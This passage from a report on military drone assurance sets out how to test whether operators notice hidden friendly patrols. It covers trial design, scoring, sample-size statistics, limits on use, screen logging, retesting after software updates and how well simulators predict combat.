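The trial with the distant patrol identifies operators who stop whenever they see a blue symbol. Trials in which only the camera reveals the error are just as necessary, because without them a display that drew operators' attention to the map would get an excellent score, even though those operators might miss a surrender.

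The patrol should be outside the frame from the start, as it is with the 5° lens described earlier if the approach begins 900 metres from the vehicle. Changing the drone's speed then changes the time pressure. After two seconds of delays, the operator has about 28 seconds to decide at 108 km/h, 9 seconds at 300 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 500 km/h. If checking the map takes eight seconds, the check is easy at 108 km/h, barely possible at 300 km/h and impossible at 500 km/h.

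Different groups of operators would use different displays: a separate map, a separate map with a warning on the video, and a video with the patrol's symbol at its edge. For each display and speed, the testers would count three things:

- **Correct stops:** the operator refuses or aborts an attack that would hit the wrong people.
- **Wrongful stops:** the operator refuses or aborts a sound attack.
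- **Missed targets:** a sound target escapes because the operator did not decide in time.

### What published methods add

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, their mental workload and whether the situation recovers. It warns against only checking that an approval button exists. For systems with a human in the loop, the Department of Defense advises testers to concentrate on whether the interface allows an informed decision. For systems with a human on the loop, it advises them to check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. A drone that needs approval and also allows an abort during the dive should go through both kinds of test.

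Two details of Bryant and Smith's experiments are worth copying. They sent a friend and an enemy along the same path in different trials, so the terrain could not explain why people shot one and spared the other. A drone test could show the same road and vehicle with and without the patrol. They also counted a shot that landed within about a metre of a figure as a decision to shoot it. Drone testers should likewise score the operator's order, whether or not the simulated warhead hits anyone.

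An independent tester should write the instructions for participants, using the rules of engagement that real crews follow. A manufacturer could otherwise word the instructions to make almost any display look careful or decisive. In earlier pilot studies, participants worried so much about shooting friends that they became too cautious, and the researchers then told them that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage.

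*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight simulator built to study how people and AI share control. Participants attacked ground targets while avoiding missiles and no-fly zones. They missed 33 percent of strikes without help, 12.5 percent with a simple autopilot and 8.3 percent with an AI that offered to take over. Their workload ratings also fell. But participants seem to have flown the three versions in the same order each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement. These are pilot data, and the study did not test whether anyone would spare a friendly unit. The hidden-friendly test could also measure workload and missed strikes, but give each group a different display so that order does not affect the results.

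A weapon that crews of two will use should be tested with crews of two, because a test of lone pilots can't detect failures of communication within a crew. *Team Combat Identification* (2021) notes that most research on telling friend from enemy has tested individuals, but its own experiment used 39 pairs.

### Why one overall score is not enough

Researchers often combine results into a single measure of how well people tell two things apart:

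d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of sound attacks that operators carry out, and F is the share of unsafe ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that operators are better at telling sound attacks from unsafe ones.

Suppose operators with one display carry out 95 percent of sound attacks and 5 percent of unsafe ones, for a d′ of 3.29. With another display, they carry out 99 percent of sound attacks and 20 percent of unsafe ones, for a d′ of 3.17. The d′ values are almost the same, but operators with the second display carry out four times as many unsafe attacks beside patrols.

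Bryant and Smith similarly found that the ten-second delay in the map clearly increased attacks on friends but did not significantly change d′. A reader of an assurance case that reported only d′ could have concluded that the delay was harmless. An assurance case should therefore report correct stops, wrongful stops and missed targets separately.

### How many trials are enough?

If operators fail to stop for a hidden patrol with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

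p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 trials, p is about 9.5 percent, so even a perfect score would not rule out operators missing almost one patrol in ten.

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 15,000 | 0.02% |

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* lists "100 flights without any issues" as insufficient proof of safety. The table shows why, as the real failure rate could still be 3 percent. Showing a rate below 1 percent takes 299 trials, because

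ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The last row shows the failure rate needed to reduce the patrol hazard to medium risk under MIL-STD-882E through operator vigilance alone. No programme is likely to run 15,000 hidden-patrol trials, which is another reason to choose a smaller warhead or block dangerous attacks automatically.

Requiring a perfect score can fail a display that meets the standard. If operators miss 0.5 percent of patrols, half the permitted rate, they have a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A programme can allow for one failure by planning 473 trials. It must choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result looks good is more likely to pass a bad display.

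Choosing between displays takes far fewer people. If operators stop for 50 percent of patrols with one display and 80 percent with another, testing about 40 operators on each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A programme could therefore compare several displays using small groups, then run the 299 trials only on the best one, at the shortest decision window it intends to allow.

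### Why 300 trials may count as 30

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated trials by one operator are not independent. An operator who always checks the map will probably stop for all ten patrols in a session, and one who never checks it may miss all ten, so trials after the first few add little information. Operators also learn, and anyone who has just encountered a hidden patrol will look for another.

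Statisticians can estimate what the repeated trials are worth. If each operator does m trials, and ρ measures how alike one operator's results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the effective number of trials is

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 30 operators each do ten hidden-patrol trials without a failure. If ρ is 0, the 300 trials show a failure rate below 1 percent. If ρ is 0.2, they count as about 107 independent trials and show a rate below about 2.8 percent. If ρ is 1, they count as 30, and the limit is 9.5 percent again. These figures are approximate, and the programme would have to estimate ρ from earlier studies because it can't be estimated from a test with no failures. Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants each did 12 trials, dealt with the same problem by using a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants.

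Machines can also make trials less independent. IDA, an American defence research institute, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. Running every trial on the same stretch of simulated road would cause a similar problem, so the trials need different scenes as well as different operators.

The cleanest design gives each of 299 operators a session of 200 attacks with a single hidden patrol somewhere in it. At one minute per attack, a session lasts three hours and 20 minutes, and the whole test takes about 1,000 operator-hours. Each session could also contain one error visible only on camera, so the same operators would supply the 299 trials needed for that type of error.

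### Limits on use

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test, so the assurance case has to state where the evidence stops. For the patrol drone, the limits might be these:

| Limit | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Armoured vehicles only | The tests didn't include lorries or people on foot |
| Area | A mapped sector that civilians have left | The map doesn't show people without radios |
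| Simultaneous engagements | One per operator | Operators in the test handled one at a time |
| Age of the map | No approval if positions are over two seconds old | Older positions make attacks on friends more likely |
| Decision window | At least nine seconds | Operators had too little time at higher speeds |

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) sorted 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems into 13 groups in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. One group concerns whether a mission could last so long, or cover so large an area, that earlier risk assessments no longer apply. They wrote the questions so that a programme can turn them into contract requirements that engineers can test. For example, "Is the area clear of civilians?" could become a requirement that the drone refuse the operator's approval outside a set area or after a set time.

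Software can enforce limits on position, time and the age of the map fairly easily, but detecting that a scene differs from those in the tests is much harder. Larwood and colleagues suggest testing somewhat beyond the expected conditions to create a safety margin, but they call validating such limits an open research question.

### Records of what the operator saw

After an accident, investigators need a record of the operator's screen as well as the drone's video. Stumborg and colleagues recommend logging a system's inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes. The patrol drone's control station should record the complete screen, the age of each map position, any warnings, the state of the link and the time of every button press. It should keep these records for refused and aborted attacks too.

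Storage is a minor obstacle. Screen video at five megabits per second takes up about 375 megabytes for a ten-minute flight, so a one-terabyte drive can hold recordings of more than 2,600 such flights.

The records would also provide a check on the assurance case. If operators in the field approve attacks in two seconds but those in the test took nine, the case's assumptions about operators' behavior don't hold. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept advice.

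### Retesting after a software update

A software update can undermine one claim in the assurance case without affecting the others. The Department of Defense recommends isolating safety-critical code so that changes to non-critical software need only light testing. It also recommends repeating failure tests after code changes.

This works well for flight control, but applying it to a display takes more caution. A software engineer may see a symbol's colour as non-critical, although it could determine whether an operator notices the patrol.

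| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Software that recognizes targets | Whether operators reject wrong targets, and whether new boxes distract them from the patrol |
| Map data or radio network | The age and accuracy of positions, and what happens when data stop |
| Layout, colours or warning sounds | Whether operators notice the patrol in time |
| Flight control or radio link | The last moment at which a stop command works, and behaviour when the link fails |
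| Warhead | The distance at which a patrol is too close, and every limit based on it |

Repeating all 299 trials after every change of colour would be impractical. The programme could instead compare the old and new displays on a smaller group. This would reveal a large deterioration but not a small one, so the programme should run the full test again after several minor updates.

The official who accepts the drone also has to understand which claims an update affects. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes ways to test such understanding for safety cases about advanced AI. An expert might change one fact and ask the decision-maker to predict the consequence, or plant an error in the case for them to find. For the drone, the expert could ask what follows if the map's delay rises from two seconds to ten, and an official who can't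 answer isn't ready to accept the risk.

### Can a simulation stand in for combat?

People in a simulator don't expect to die or kill anyone, and few have been awake for 30 hours. Bryant and Smith acknowledge that their simulation was simple and that weather and stress could change the results. The Department of Defense cautions that methods for testing human-machine teams assume fairly predictable human responses, an assumption that may not hold under stress.

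This objection weakens a good result much more than a bad one. If rested operators in a quiet room miss the patrol, there is little reason to expect tired operators under fire to do better. Some might take more care with real lives at stake, but a manufacturer would need evidence of that. If the rested operators stop every time, the display has passed only an early test.

Some research supports going further with simulation. *Examining cognition in action* found that laboratory tests of soldiers' attention predicted their performance in combat drills with synthetic rifles and projected scenes. The drills were also simulated, so this doesn't show that either the tests or the drills predict behaviour in battle. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* came closer to real conditions. Participants in a military training course fought each other with non-lethal ammunition,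 and the researchers compared the accuracy of their perceptions with the level of a stress hormone in their saliva. Drone operators could do a similar exercise before a test session.

A programme can also check the simulator against live tests. The Department of Defense recommends combining simulated and live tests and adding more live elements as a system matures. After the 299 simulated trials, 30 operators could fly real drones with inert warheads towards an empty vehicle, with a patrol's radio placed nearby and nobody in danger. Thirty perfect results would add only modest evidence of safety, but three or more failures would strongly suggest that the simulator had made the task too easy. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of that many failures would be only about 0.3 percent.

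### Would this delay useful defences?

Testing takes time, and people may die while a working interceptor waits for approval. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases can be slow, complex and expensive. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a separate work from Devitt's, argues more broadly that it is paradoxical to develop autonomous systems and then restrict what they can do to meet requirements for human control.

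With 20 simulators and two sessions a day, 299 operators could finish the hidden-friendly test in eight days. Finding that many trained operators during a war would be much harder, and a small army might have to accept weaker evidence. Early testing can save time. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls tests of human-machine teamwork during development critical to avoiding costly rework. Moving the patrol's symbol onto the video, for example, is much easier before thousands of control stations have reached the troops.

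An army can also approve a weapon in stages. After testing the stop command and what happens when the link fails, it could quickly approve an interceptor for use against Shaheds in airspace cleared of crewed aircraft. It would approve flights near friendly helicopters only once it had evidence that operators notice the helicopters. An emergency approval should have an end date so that it doesn't become the permanent standard.

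The urgent need for interceptors does not justify skipping the test for an attack drone that will fly close to friendly soldiers. Until its operators pass, a commander can keep using the drone where no friendly patrol is within range of the warhead.
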